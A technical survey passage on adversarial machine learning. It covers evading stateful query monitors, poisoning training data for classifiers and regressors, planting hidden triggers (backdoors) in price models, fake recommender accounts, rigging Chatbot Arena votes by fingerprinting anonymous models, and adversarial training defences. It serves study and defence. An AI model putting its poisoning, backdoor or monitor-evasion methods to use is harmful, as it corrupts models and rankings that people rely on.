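Hiding the model's scores raised the median number of queries needed for a targeted attack more than 200-fold in 2018 tests. It now offers little protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong label, since recent methods often need only dozens of queries. Forcing a particular label still takes many more. In 2019 tests on ResNet-50, the targeted attack by Chen and colleagues still had a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.091 after 20,000 queries, nearly twice the maximum that Ilyas and colleagues allowed.

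How much a rate limit slows an attack depends on the limit and on how many queries the attack needs. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so an attacker could send 11,550 queries in under seven minutes and 2.7 million in 25 hours. JD SnapShop allowed 500 a day, at which rate 11,550 queries would take 23 days and a million would take more than five years. But reordering five products there took 200 queries, which is within one day's limit. Attackers can also open more accounts, and a rate limit doesn't stop an attacker who prepares an input on a surrogate model and sends it once.

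Some defenders instead look for suspicious patterns of queries. Attacks that follow the boundary or estimate gradients send many nearly identical inputs. To detect them, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing a short description of every query and raising an alarm if a new one is too close to those already stored. This system kept a separate store for each account, so an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 system caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. Blacklight compares queries from all accounts and rejects those that match.

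The Blacklight defence cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), but those attacks were not designed to evade it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) was less favourable, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an attacker can keep queries different enough from one another to avoid raising an alarm. Liu and colleagues also report that Blacklight did not detect their attack.

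Monitors may work better if they look at more than the similarity between queries. *MalProtect* (2023) tested monitors for malware detectors. Repeated queries got malware past unmonitored detectors more than 70% of the time on average, and past earlier monitors more than 60% of the time in most cases. The paper's own monitor, which does not rely on similarity alone, kept the rate to about 18% at most. *Query Provenance Analysis* proposes examining the whole history of queries instead of comparing them one by one.

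Similar queries are also common in ordinary use. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which a similarity monitor may flag as an attack. Such false alarms are probably a worse problem for models that predict prices or rank items. A homeowner who changes the floor area in a valuation tool to see what an extension would add is measuring a finite difference, as an attacker would. Thousands of shoppers send the same search on the same day. A similarity monitor may also miss real attacks, such as the fake histories of Yue and colleagues, which differ from one another and look like real customers' choices.

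## Poisoning the training data

A poisoning attacker changes the records from which a model learns, so the damage appears later, on inputs that the attacker may never touch. Unlike the corpus poisoning of search collections, this changes the model itself. The attacker has to anticipate how the learner will respond to the false records, which gives the problem two levels:

choose the false records P to maximise A(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(C ∪ P, w).

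C is the clean data, L is the training loss and A is the quantity the attacker tries to maximize, usually the fitted model's error on separate clean data. For example, an attacker might add invented sales to the training data of a house-price model. The learner then fits the model to the real and invented sales together, and A increases as the model's estimates get worse.

The attacker can still use gradient ascent, but must know how the fitted weights change when a false record changes. For linear regression, an exact formula for this change follows from the fact that the gradient of the training loss must stay zero at the fitted weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* runs a shortened training and differentiates backwards through its steps to estimate the change.

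The output type determines what a false record can contain. An attacker can only change a class label to another class, but can change a numerical label by any amount. Many rankings are built from preferences, such as "A is better than B", which an attacker can reverse or invent.

### Class labels, flipped or left correct

Suppose a spam filter's training data contains nine nearly identical emails, seven labelled legitimate and two labelled spam. An attacker has to flip three labels to make spam the majority, because each flip changes only one email's label. According to *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), early optimised attacks on classifiers copied some training records, flipped their labels, and then adjusted the inputs while keeping the new labels fixed.

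Other attacks leave every label correct. A spammer can send an email that contains every word in the dictionary. The email is correctly labelled as spam, but a filter that learns from it will treat ordinary words as signs of spam and may block legitimate mail. A defence called RONI trains the filter with and without each email and rejects those that reduce accuracy. This works when one email does a lot of damage, but not when the attacker spreads the damage over many emails.

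Attacks on image classifiers can be harder to detect. An attacker who wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a cat "dog" perturbs a photograph of a dog until a network's internal features for it resemble those of the cat. Anyone checking the data sees a correctly labelled dog, but training on it shifts the classifier's decision boundary so that the cat photograph is classified as "dog".

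### One false price

Five houses with one to five rooms have sold for £100,000 per room, so a least-squares line fits them perfectly. An attacker adds a sixth record, a five-room house sold for nothing. The line becomes

price = £125,000 + £37,500 × rooms.

The estimate for a five-room house falls from £500,000 to £312,500, and the estimate for a one-room house rises from £100,000 to £162,500. If the false house had three rooms instead, the line would keep its original slope and drop by £50,000. The mean squared error on the real houses would be less than a quarter as large, because a point at the end of the line has more leverage than one in the middle.

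Every £100,000 taken off the false price lowers the slope by another £12,500, and the only limit is the lowest price the learner will accept. Researchers therefore usually confine false labels to the range of the real ones. In this example, the false price could then be no lower than £100,000, which would still halve the slope to £50,000 per room.

### Optimised and statistical attacks on regression

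Jagielski and colleagues adapted the attacks on classifiers to linear regression. Their optimised attack copies random training records, moves their labels to the opposite side of the range, and adjusts the records by following the gradient, usually changing inputs and labels together. A statistical attack draws random records with the same mean and covariance as the training data, moves every input to the end of its range, and picks whichever extreme label is further from the model's prediction. The statistical attack takes a fraction of a second, compared with several minutes for the optimised attack on house prices, but is usually somewhat less effective.

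One study tested attacks on 1,400 records each of house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value. At 20% poisoning, one model's recommended warfarin dose changed by more than 139% for half the patients and by more than 358% for a tenth of them. The attacks usually worked about as well when the attacker computed them on a substitute dataset.

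The freedom to set labels helped the attacker, but the benefit depended on how it was used. In one test on house prices, the attack adapted from classifiers produced an error of 0.054. Starting the false labels at the extremes of the range raised this to 0.172. Letting the search adjust the labels made no real difference by itself (0.052), but the error reached 0.369 when the attacker also measured the attack's effect on separate validation data.

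### How TRIM removes false records

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM. The defender estimates how many of the records are clean, here n, and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the error of every record in the dataset under this model.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

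In the house example, n is 5. If the first random choice leaves out the one-room house, the false record has an error of £294,000, and the largest error among the real records is £206,000. So TRIM drops the false record, and the next fit recovers the true line.

TRIM can also get stuck. If the first choice leaves out the real five-room house, the fitted line is flat at £200,000. The error is then £300,000 for that house and £200,000 for the false record, so TRIM keeps the false record and stops. The result is worse than an ordinary fit to all six records. The other five starts all lead to the true line, so running TRIM several times from different starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss solves the problem here.

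TRIM's guarantee applies only to the best possible choice of n records, which TRIM may not find. With ordinary least squares and one false record for every five clean ones, a model trained on that choice has an error on at least 80% of the clean records that is at most 1.25 times the error of a model trained on clean data. In the tests, TRIM stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's error. Older methods for handling outliers were unreliable. One attack on a house-price model raised its error about 60-fold, and using Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, more than tripled that raised error.

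### Stealthy poisoning

TRIM assumes that false records have larger errors than real ones. An attacker has a reason to avoid this, because a defender who notices the poisoning may discard the whole dataset. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* therefore has the attacker maximise

α · damage − (1 − α) · risk of detection.

At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values give stealthier attacks. The risk depends on where the false records lie relative to the line fitted to clean data. If σ is the standard deviation of the clean records' errors, the risk for one false record at a distance e from that line is proportional to

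(e − σ)² · (e + σ)² = (e² − σ²)².

This is zero when the record lies exactly σ from the line. If the clean errors are normally distributed, a filter strict enough to catch the false record would also discard the roughly 32% of clean records that lie further away. The paper also divides damage and risk by reference values. Without this step, the risk term dominates, and the false records jump from far outside the clean data to well inside it as soon as α falls to 0.6.

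The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The experiments poisoned up to 45% of the records in datasets on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. That is a large share, but the paper argues it is realistic for sensor data, since many devices of the same make have the same weakness.

Stealthier attacks did less damage than other attacks when there was no defence, but often did more when there was one. The paper measures a defence by its gain, the percentage by which it reduces the error, so a defence that raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 has a gain of −25%. For the stealthiest attacks, at α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain, and the owner would have done better to train on all the data. Even against attacks that weren't designed to be stealthy, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.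 The defences tended to do even worse for small neural networks trained on the loan data.

The defences fail for the same reason that TRIM got stuck on the five-room house. With enough false records, the fitted line moves so far towards them that real records have the larger errors. In a synthetic test, this began to happen when about 24% of the records were false, even though TRIM was given their exact number. In the main experiments, defences that needed an estimate of that number always removed 40% of the records. This may have caused some of the harm at low poisoning rates, where most of the discarded records were real. It also helps explain why TRIM looks much better in the 2018 results, where poisoning stopped at 20% and the false records lay at the extremes.

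The paper's own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need to know how many records are false. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value and a variance:

σ\*² = noise in the data + uncertainty about the weights.

It rejects records that are too many standard deviations from their predicted values. False records that disagree with the clean data raise the estimated noise, σ\*, which widens the accepted band. For example, if poisoning doubles σ\* from £20,000 to £40,000, a limit of 1.5σ\* rises from £30,000 to £60,000. Real records that the tilted line fits badly are then more likely to be kept, but so are some false ones.

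BayesClean was competitive at low poisoning rates and beat most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false. The DUTI defence also did well, but it needs a small set of trusted records and did poorly on Boston house prices. BayesClean had negative gains in some tests on neural networks.

The experiments used a strict threshold, rejecting every label more than half a standard deviation from the predicted value. If errors were normally distributed, this would remove about 62% of a clean dataset. The paper's formula also differs from the band described in its text, because it compares the absolute values of the label and the upper limit. With a predicted value of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula would accept a label of −2, even though it lies outside the band.

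### Hidden triggers in regression

Poisoning that raises a model's overall error may be noticed when the owner tests the model. A backdoor, or hidden trigger, avoids this by changing the prediction only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

A linear price model shows how this works. Let z be 1 if a listing contains an odd phrase that no real listing uses, and 0 otherwise, so that the model is

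price = w·x + v·z.

The attacker copies k real listings, adds the phrase to each copy and lowers its price by £50,000. Least squares can fit the false records by setting v to about −£50,000 and leaving w almost unchanged. Ordinary listings get almost the same estimates as before, but adding the phrase to a listing lowers its estimate by about £50,000.

A penalty on large weights weakens the trigger when there are few false records. If the learner adds λv² to the sum of squared errors and w stays fixed, the fitted value is

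v = −£50,000 · k / (k + λ).

With λ = 10, a single false record lowers the predicted price by about £4,500, and 90 such records lower it by £45,000. TRIM offers little protection, because once the model has learned the trigger, its errors on the false records are small.

The same method could target a network that estimates the direction of a driver's head from a photograph. The attacker adds a small sticker to some training pictures and either labels them all "straight ahead" or adds 30 degrees to each true angle. The first resembles a backdoor that makes a classifier output one chosen class. The second has no equivalent for unordered classes and may be harder to detect. For each class, a defender can search for a pattern that makes a classifier assign most images to that class, but an angle can take any value.

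Jagielski and colleagues note that their two-level formulation also covers attacks on chosen predictions, which they compare to backdoors in classifiers. However, they tested only attacks meant to raise the overall error, as did *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks*.

### Fake profiles in recommenders

Recommenders learn from what people buy, rate or click, so an attacker can poison one by creating fake accounts. Each account's activity typically combines the promoted product with popular ones, which link the account to many real shoppers.

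For example, a shop might measure how closely two products are related by

number of people who bought both / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second).

Suppose a bestselling tent has 400 buyers. A sleeping bag has 100 buyers, 60 of whom also bought the tent, so its similarity score with the tent is 60/√(400 × 100) = 0.30. The attacker's lamp has 25 buyers, five of whom bought the tent, so it scores 0.05. After 46 fake accounts buy both the tent and the lamp, the lamp scores 0.287 and the sleeping bag 0.284. The shop now recommends the lamp first to everyone who looks at the tent.

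The number of accounts needed depends on the rival's score, as does the change needed when an attacker alters a product photo. The fake purchases change the recommendations for everyone who views the tent, whereas adding items to one person's history changes only that person's recommendations. Forty-six accounts that bought the same two products would look suspicious, so the attacker can add random purchases to make the accounts look different. These extra purchases cost more if the shop counts only paid orders.

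### False votes in pairwise rankings

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, lets a user send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))),

where θ_i and θ_j are the scores. The site fits the scores to all the votes and sorts the models.

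A vote raises model i's score θ_i in proportion to 1 − p if the model wins and lowers it in proportion to p if it loses, where p is the predicted probability that it wins. If a strong model should beat a weak one 95% of the time, a win raises its score by 0.05 units and a loss lowers it by 0.95, so an attacker can shift the scores far more by voting for the unexpected result.

A few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes whose removal would change the order most. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models in a Chatbot Arena dataset. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Outsiders can't normally delete votes, so this measures the ranking's fragility rather than an attack. MT-bench,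 which uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, was much steadier, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

An attacker who wants to add false votes to a leaderboard must first recognise the anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with a simple classifier that counts the words in each response. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier could identify most of the 22 tested models more than 95% of the time. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 false votes, and from 129th to 125th took 381. The chosen model rarely appeared, so the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts in the first case and 24,000 in the second.

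Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoid most of this waste by voting in every battle. A vote between two other models can help the attacker's model because all the scores are linked. It might lower the score of the rival ranked just above. Or, if the attacker's model has won half its battles against model C, a vote for C against a third model raises C's score and tends to raise the score of the attacker's model too.

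With 20,000 false votes, this strategy raised models by about ten places, compared with four for voting only in the chosen model's battles. It still raised them by five or six places when the chosen model never appeared. These gains were not at the top of the table, however, since the model started 92nd out of 129 in the tests with fuller results. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker sometimes misidentified them, the average gain was about five places.

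Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, study the problem more generally. To put item i₀ first, their attacker changes the comparisons until the scores satisfy θ_i ≤ θ_i₀ for every other item i. As in the attacks on image search, the attacker replaces a goal about ranks with inequalities between scores. They prove that an attacker with complete information can make two common methods produce the desired ranking. One method, HodgeRank, fits the scores by least squares, so attacking it is similar to poisoning a regression. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, consider an attacker who invents comparisons while the site is still collecting data and cannot know what later voters will do.

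### Stopping false votes

The simplest filter discards votes that contradict the current scores too strongly. Min and colleagues discarded every upset in which the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning. This removes the votes with the most influence, but their two attacks still raised the target model by six and seven places. The filter would also discard real upsets, which the site needs to correct wrong scores.

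Another approach is to calculate how likely a user's votes would be if they came from an ordinary visitor, and flag users whose votes are too improbable. When attackers made about 20% of their votes normal, the detection rate for one strategy fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* suggests publishing slightly altered scores, so that attackers who copy the public ranking to look normal are easier to detect. Altering the scores more catches more attackers but makes the public ranking less accurate.

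Defences can also make each vote more expensive. The paper estimates that an attack would cost about $440 without them, mostly for training the classifier. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. The 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth place to first would then cost about $450,000. That estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues trained a classifier that also recognised models from prompts it had not seen. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. At the time, its developers knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

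Some ranking methods are designed to withstand false votes. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies this for the Bradley–Terry model, assuming that the attacker completely corrupts some pairs of items and leaves the others alone. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) allows malicious voters on every pair. Its method has the same voters compare an item with several others, adds up each voter's answers in many combinations, and looks for voters whose totals lie far from the median. If too many voters stand out on one combination, it removes those voters.

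This works as long as the share of malicious voters is below half by some fixed margin. Datar and colleagues prove that no method can work reliably for all possible scores once malicious voters reach half. They can then vote as honest people would if the true scores were different, and no one can tell from the data which group is honest. TRIM has the same limit, since it requires more clean records than false ones. On a public website, though, the limit applies to accounts rather than people, so one person with enough accounts can make up the majority.

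## Adversarial training for each output type

Adversarial training protects a finished model against altered inputs. While the model is still learning, the developer attacks it with such inputs and trains it on them. Defences against poisoning instead protect the data that a model learns from.

In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over the training data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

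where y is the correct output for x and L is the training loss. Researchers call this the min-max objective. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that does most damage to the current model. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. In practice, training alternates between a few steps of PGD on each batch of examples and one update of the parameters. With ten PGD steps, it needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

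### Linear regression and the link to regularisation

For a linear regressor, the inner maximum has an exact formula, so training needs no PGD. Let r = w·x − y be the residual, the error on the unaltered input. The attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖\* either way, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, and does most harm by pushing in the direction of the existing error. The largest squared error is therefore

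(|r| + ε‖w‖\*)².

The house-price model with weights (3, 4) has a dual norm of 7 under an ℓ∞ budget. If the residual is 0.5 (£50,000) and ε is 0.1, the loss rises from 0.25 to (0.5 + 0.7)² = 1.44. Multiplying out the square gives

r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*² = 0.25 + 0.70 + 0.49.

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard way to stop a model from overfitting. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Under an ℓ2 budget, it depends on the length of w, as in ridge regression.

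The match is not exact, because the middle term also depends on the residual. Suppose every training input is 1 or −1 and the correct output is always three times the input. Ridge regression with a penalty of λw² gives w = 3/(1 + λ), so any penalty shrinks the weight. Adversarial training minimises (|3 − w| + ε|w|)², and the best weight is 3 for every ε below 1. At ε = 1, the attacker can turn both inputs into 0, so the input carries no information. For any larger ε, the best weight is 0.

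Ribeiro and colleagues proved a related result in 2023 for linear models with more weights than training examples. If the budget is below a threshold, adversarial training produces the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, including any noise in it.

For a neural network, a developer can approximate the inner maximum by adding ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient to the training loss. This gradient penalty avoids running an attack, but it assumes the loss is nearly linear within the budget, which is often false for deep networks.

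### Classifiers

The method of Mądry and colleagues applies the min-max objective directly, with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. A later method, TRADES, separates accuracy from stability. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, gives its objective as a sum of two losses, which amounts to

L(C(x), y) + λ · D(C(x), C(x + δ)),

where C(x) is the list of class probabilities for x, and D measures how far the attack moves them.

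Suppose a network with two classes gives a photograph of a dog a 0.9 probability of being a dog, and an attack lowers this to 0.6. The loss in Mądry's method is −log 0.6 = 0.51. In TRADES, the first term is −log 0.9 = 0.11 and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.23. The total is 0.33 with λ = 1 and 1.46 with λ = 6. A higher λ gives more weight to robustness relative to accuracy on unaltered pictures. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be computed for unlabelled pictures.

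*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much such training lowers clean accuracy. It compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained models came from the RobustBench leaderboard, which scores them with AutoAttack. The table gives average accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has small photographs of 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones of 1,000 classes.

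| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture. It gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers performance than a comparison with the best ordinary models, which often have stronger architectures. The estimate may still be too low, because some of the robust models also used extra training data.

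The most robust model on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which is 5.9 points higher. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest such gap on this test, at 4.3 points. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so these figures may miss later progress.

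Even the best of these models mislabels a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can change each colour value by 8 steps out of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and say that weak evaluations have often held back progress. They consider this robustness necessary but not sufficient for security, since a real attacker need not stay within a limit on pixel changes. They worry more that research has moved to language models, where the attacker's goal and the limits on an attack are much harder to define. The benchmark supports their claim that progress has been slow, but it also shows some progress, since the best CIFAR-10 model is 22 points more robust than the average entry.

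### Regressors

Nguyen and Raff's stability regulariser, from *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, penalises only those changes in a regressor's prediction that are larger than the training data justify. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Find the nearest other example in the training data. Note how far away it is and how much its true value differs.
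2. Draw 100 random points around the original example, within a radius proportional to that distance.
3. Compute how much the prediction changes at each point.
4. Ignore any change no larger than the difference in true value, square the others, and add the average to the training loss with a weight of λ.

For example, suppose a house sold for £500,000 and the most similar house sold for £520,000. A random point that moves the estimate by £15,000 adds nothing to the loss, while one that moves it by £30,000 adds the square of the full £30,000.

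This method uses random points instead of the worst-case perturbation, so it is related to adversarial training but is not a form of it. Random noise usually moves a prediction much less than an attack does, and Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their samples may miss the region where the adversarial examples lie. They tested the method on small networks with a ten-step PGD attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on four of their six prediction tasks.

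| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Gradient penalty, attacked | Stability regulariser, clean | Stability regulariser, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 37.3 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 1,910 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94 | 522 | 376 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.157 | 0.062 | 0.251 |

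The regulariser had the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks. Nearly all of its sevenfold improvement on the murder data came from a better fit to unaltered data, since the attack added only 170 to the undefended model's error. The house price results are better evidence of robustness, because the error under attack halved while the clean error barely changed. On the CT scans, the regulariser improved robustness but raised the clean error by about 50%. The gradient penalty performed best on the malware data, at 29 times the strength its derivation prescribes. The comparison did not include ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

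Adversarial training normally assumes a single worst attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead assume a probability distribution over attacks and train the model on inputs drawn from it. If the distribution puts all its probability on the worst attack and the model has a single set of parameters, their method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. They used Bayesian neural networks, which have a distribution over their weights. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting wine quality, with an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD+ is a stronger attack that also tries to make the model uncertain.

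| Training | Clean | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 |
| Mixture of several kinds of attack | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Under the strongest attack, the best defended model's error of 0.96 is far below 22.47, but about the same as that of a model that predicts the average rating for every wine. Such a model would have an error of roughly 0.9 to 1, depending on whether the ratings were standardised, and no attack could change it. The defended model does better than this on unaltered wines.

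The comparison with ordinary adversarial training also seems biased toward the new methods. The ordinary version was trained on one-step attacks but tested on 50-step attacks, and training on one-step attacks can leave a network vulnerable to longer ones. On a second dataset, on the energy efficiency of buildings, the network-generated attacks gave less protection. The error under PGD+ rose from 2.25 to 5.91, compared with 2.27 to 4.69 for the mixture.

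Arce and colleagues also tried leaving the training unchanged and estimating the original input at prediction time. This kept the error on the wine data between 1.07 and 1.15 under every attack, but the error on unaltered wines was already above 1.1. The method also requires the whole training set for every prediction.

### Regressors that fit their training data too closely

Neural networks often fit their training data almost exactly, which is called interpolation. This can be harmless on ordinary inputs, but Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that it damages robustness when the training values contain noise.

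If a house in the training data sold for £40,000 more than it was worth, a model that interpolates the data will predict the inflated price for that house. Few other houses have exactly the same inputs, so the error rarely matters without an attacker. But an attacker can alter any similar house's inputs to match, which makes the model repeat the error.

The attacker chooses the training house with the largest error within reach, so more training data can make the problem worse. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £20,000, the largest of 10 is typically about £37,000 and the largest of 100 about £55,000. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In one of their simulations, increasing the training set from 80 points to 300 reduced the average squared error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121 for a smooth method that does not interpolate, but raised it from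 1.233 to 2.246 for one that does.

The result applies to any method that fits noisy data closely enough, so a looser fit can avoid it but a better network architecture cannot. Peng and Yang trained a network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the error on unaltered test cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Robustness peaked after about 20 passes and ordinary accuracy after 30. The effect was weaker when the network used all the available inputs, probably because training points are further apart in more dimensions.

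Peng and Yang did not test adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues' result suggests it would not always help, since a linear model trained adversarially with a small enough perturbation budget can still fit noisy data exactly.

### Why image rankers collapse

Image search models usually train on triplets of a query image, a good match and a worse match. Applying the min-max objective directly means perturbing all three images to make the triplet loss as large as possible, then training on the result. Zhou and colleagues found that this makes the model collapse, mapping all images to nearly the same point.

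When the attacked triplets are too hard to learn from, the easiest way to reduce the triplet loss is for the network to collapse, mapping every picture to one point. With a training margin of 0.2, an attack that leaves the matching picture p at a distance of 1.2 from the query and the non-matching picture n at 0.4 produces a loss of 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.0. If the network collapses, all distances are zero and the loss is 0.2. No attack can raise this loss, but the network is useless for search.

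Ke points out another difficulty in adapting classification defences to ranking. The right position for an image in a ranker's output space depends on where the network puts all the other images and moves throughout training, whereas an image's correct label in classification is fixed.

### Two triplet defences

Every ranking attack has to move a point, so the first defence by Zhou and colleagues, the embedding-shifted triplet, perturbs each of the three pictures separately to move its point as far as possible from its original position. It then computes the ordinary triplet loss on the perturbed pictures. This avoids collapse, but the points may move in any direction. Suppose p is 0.5 from the query and n is 0.4, so the order is wrong and the loss is 0.3. If the perturbation moves n out to 0.9, the loss drops to zero and the network learns nothing from a triplet it had ranked incorrectly.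 A point can also land among pictures of another kind, and the gradient then pushes it the wrong way.

The second defence, the anti-collapse triplet, gives the perturbation a fixed purpose:

1. Perturb p and n together to bring their points as close to each other as possible.
2. Leave the query unaltered.
3. Compute the triplet loss on the unaltered query and the two perturbed pictures.
4. Update the network, which pulls p towards the query and pushes n away.

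Suppose p starts at a distance of 0.3 from the query and n at 0.9, which gives a loss of zero. If the attack moves them to 0.55 and 0.65, the loss becomes 0.1 and the network learns to keep them further apart. If the attack makes the two points coincide, the loss is 0.2, the same as for a collapsed network. The network therefore can no longer easily reduce the loss by collapsing.

To compare defences, Zhou and colleagues combined nine attacks into one robustness score. The nine include candidate and query attacks that raise or lower an item, attacks that move the query's point far away or towards a random picture, and attacks on the top result. The researchers convert each outcome to a scale from 0 to 100 and average them. For example, an item that an attacker wants to raise starts halfway down the list, at 50%. If the attack brings it to 15.5%, the model gets 2 × 15.5 = 31 points for that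 attack.

The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of unaltered queries whose top result is in the same class as the query, followed by the robustness score with a budget of 8/255. CUB contains bird photographs, and its test species do not appear in the training set.

| Data | No defence | Embedding-shifted triplet | Anti-collapse triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 53.9 / 3.8 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
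| Cars | 62.5 / 3.6 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 43.4 / 38.6 |
| Product photos | 62.9 / 4.0 | 46.0 / 31.7 | 47.5 / 50.8 |

On the bird dataset, the first defence cost the model most of its accuracy and added almost no robustness. Leaving the query unaltered raised the robustness score from 5.3 to 26.6 and Recall@1 from 8.5 to 13.6, which supports the explanation that the gradients had been misleading. The anti-collapse triplet did better on both measures, but its accuracy was still only half that of the undefended model.

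The combined score also does not show large differences between attacks. On the bird dataset, the anti-collapse model scored 62 points for resisting candidate attacks that lower an item's rank. But attacks on the top result reduced the model's Recall@1 to between 9.4 and 14.9, and the original top result stayed in the top four only 1% of the time when an attacker tried to push it out.

### Staying close to the original model

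Later defences control the difficulty of the attacked triplets more precisely. Hardness manipulation perturbs each triplet to a chosen difficulty, while CA-TRIDE perturbs queries and candidates separately and adjusts to how close the model is to collapse. According to Kira and colleagues, published defences of this kind still reduce clean Recall@1 by about 15 to 26 points on the bird and product photos.

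Those defences train fairly small networks. A developer who starts from a large pretrained model can instead try to preserve what it already does well. A method called FARE fine-tunes the model to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖²,

where f₀ is the frozen original model and f is the new one. The attacked picture should land where the original model put the unaltered one. The target stays fixed, which avoids the moving positions that Ke describes, and FARE needs no labels.

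Croce and colleagues found a case where this training improved accuracy as well as robustness. FARE raised one version of CLIP's agreement with people's similarity judgments from 85.1% to 91.1% on unaltered pictures, and from 0% to 71.8% under attack. Other versions also improved. People ignore tiny changes in pixel values, so a model that learns to ignore them may come closer to human judgment. That explanation would not apply to tasks where fine detail matters, and Croce and colleagues note that robustness usually lowers accuracy.

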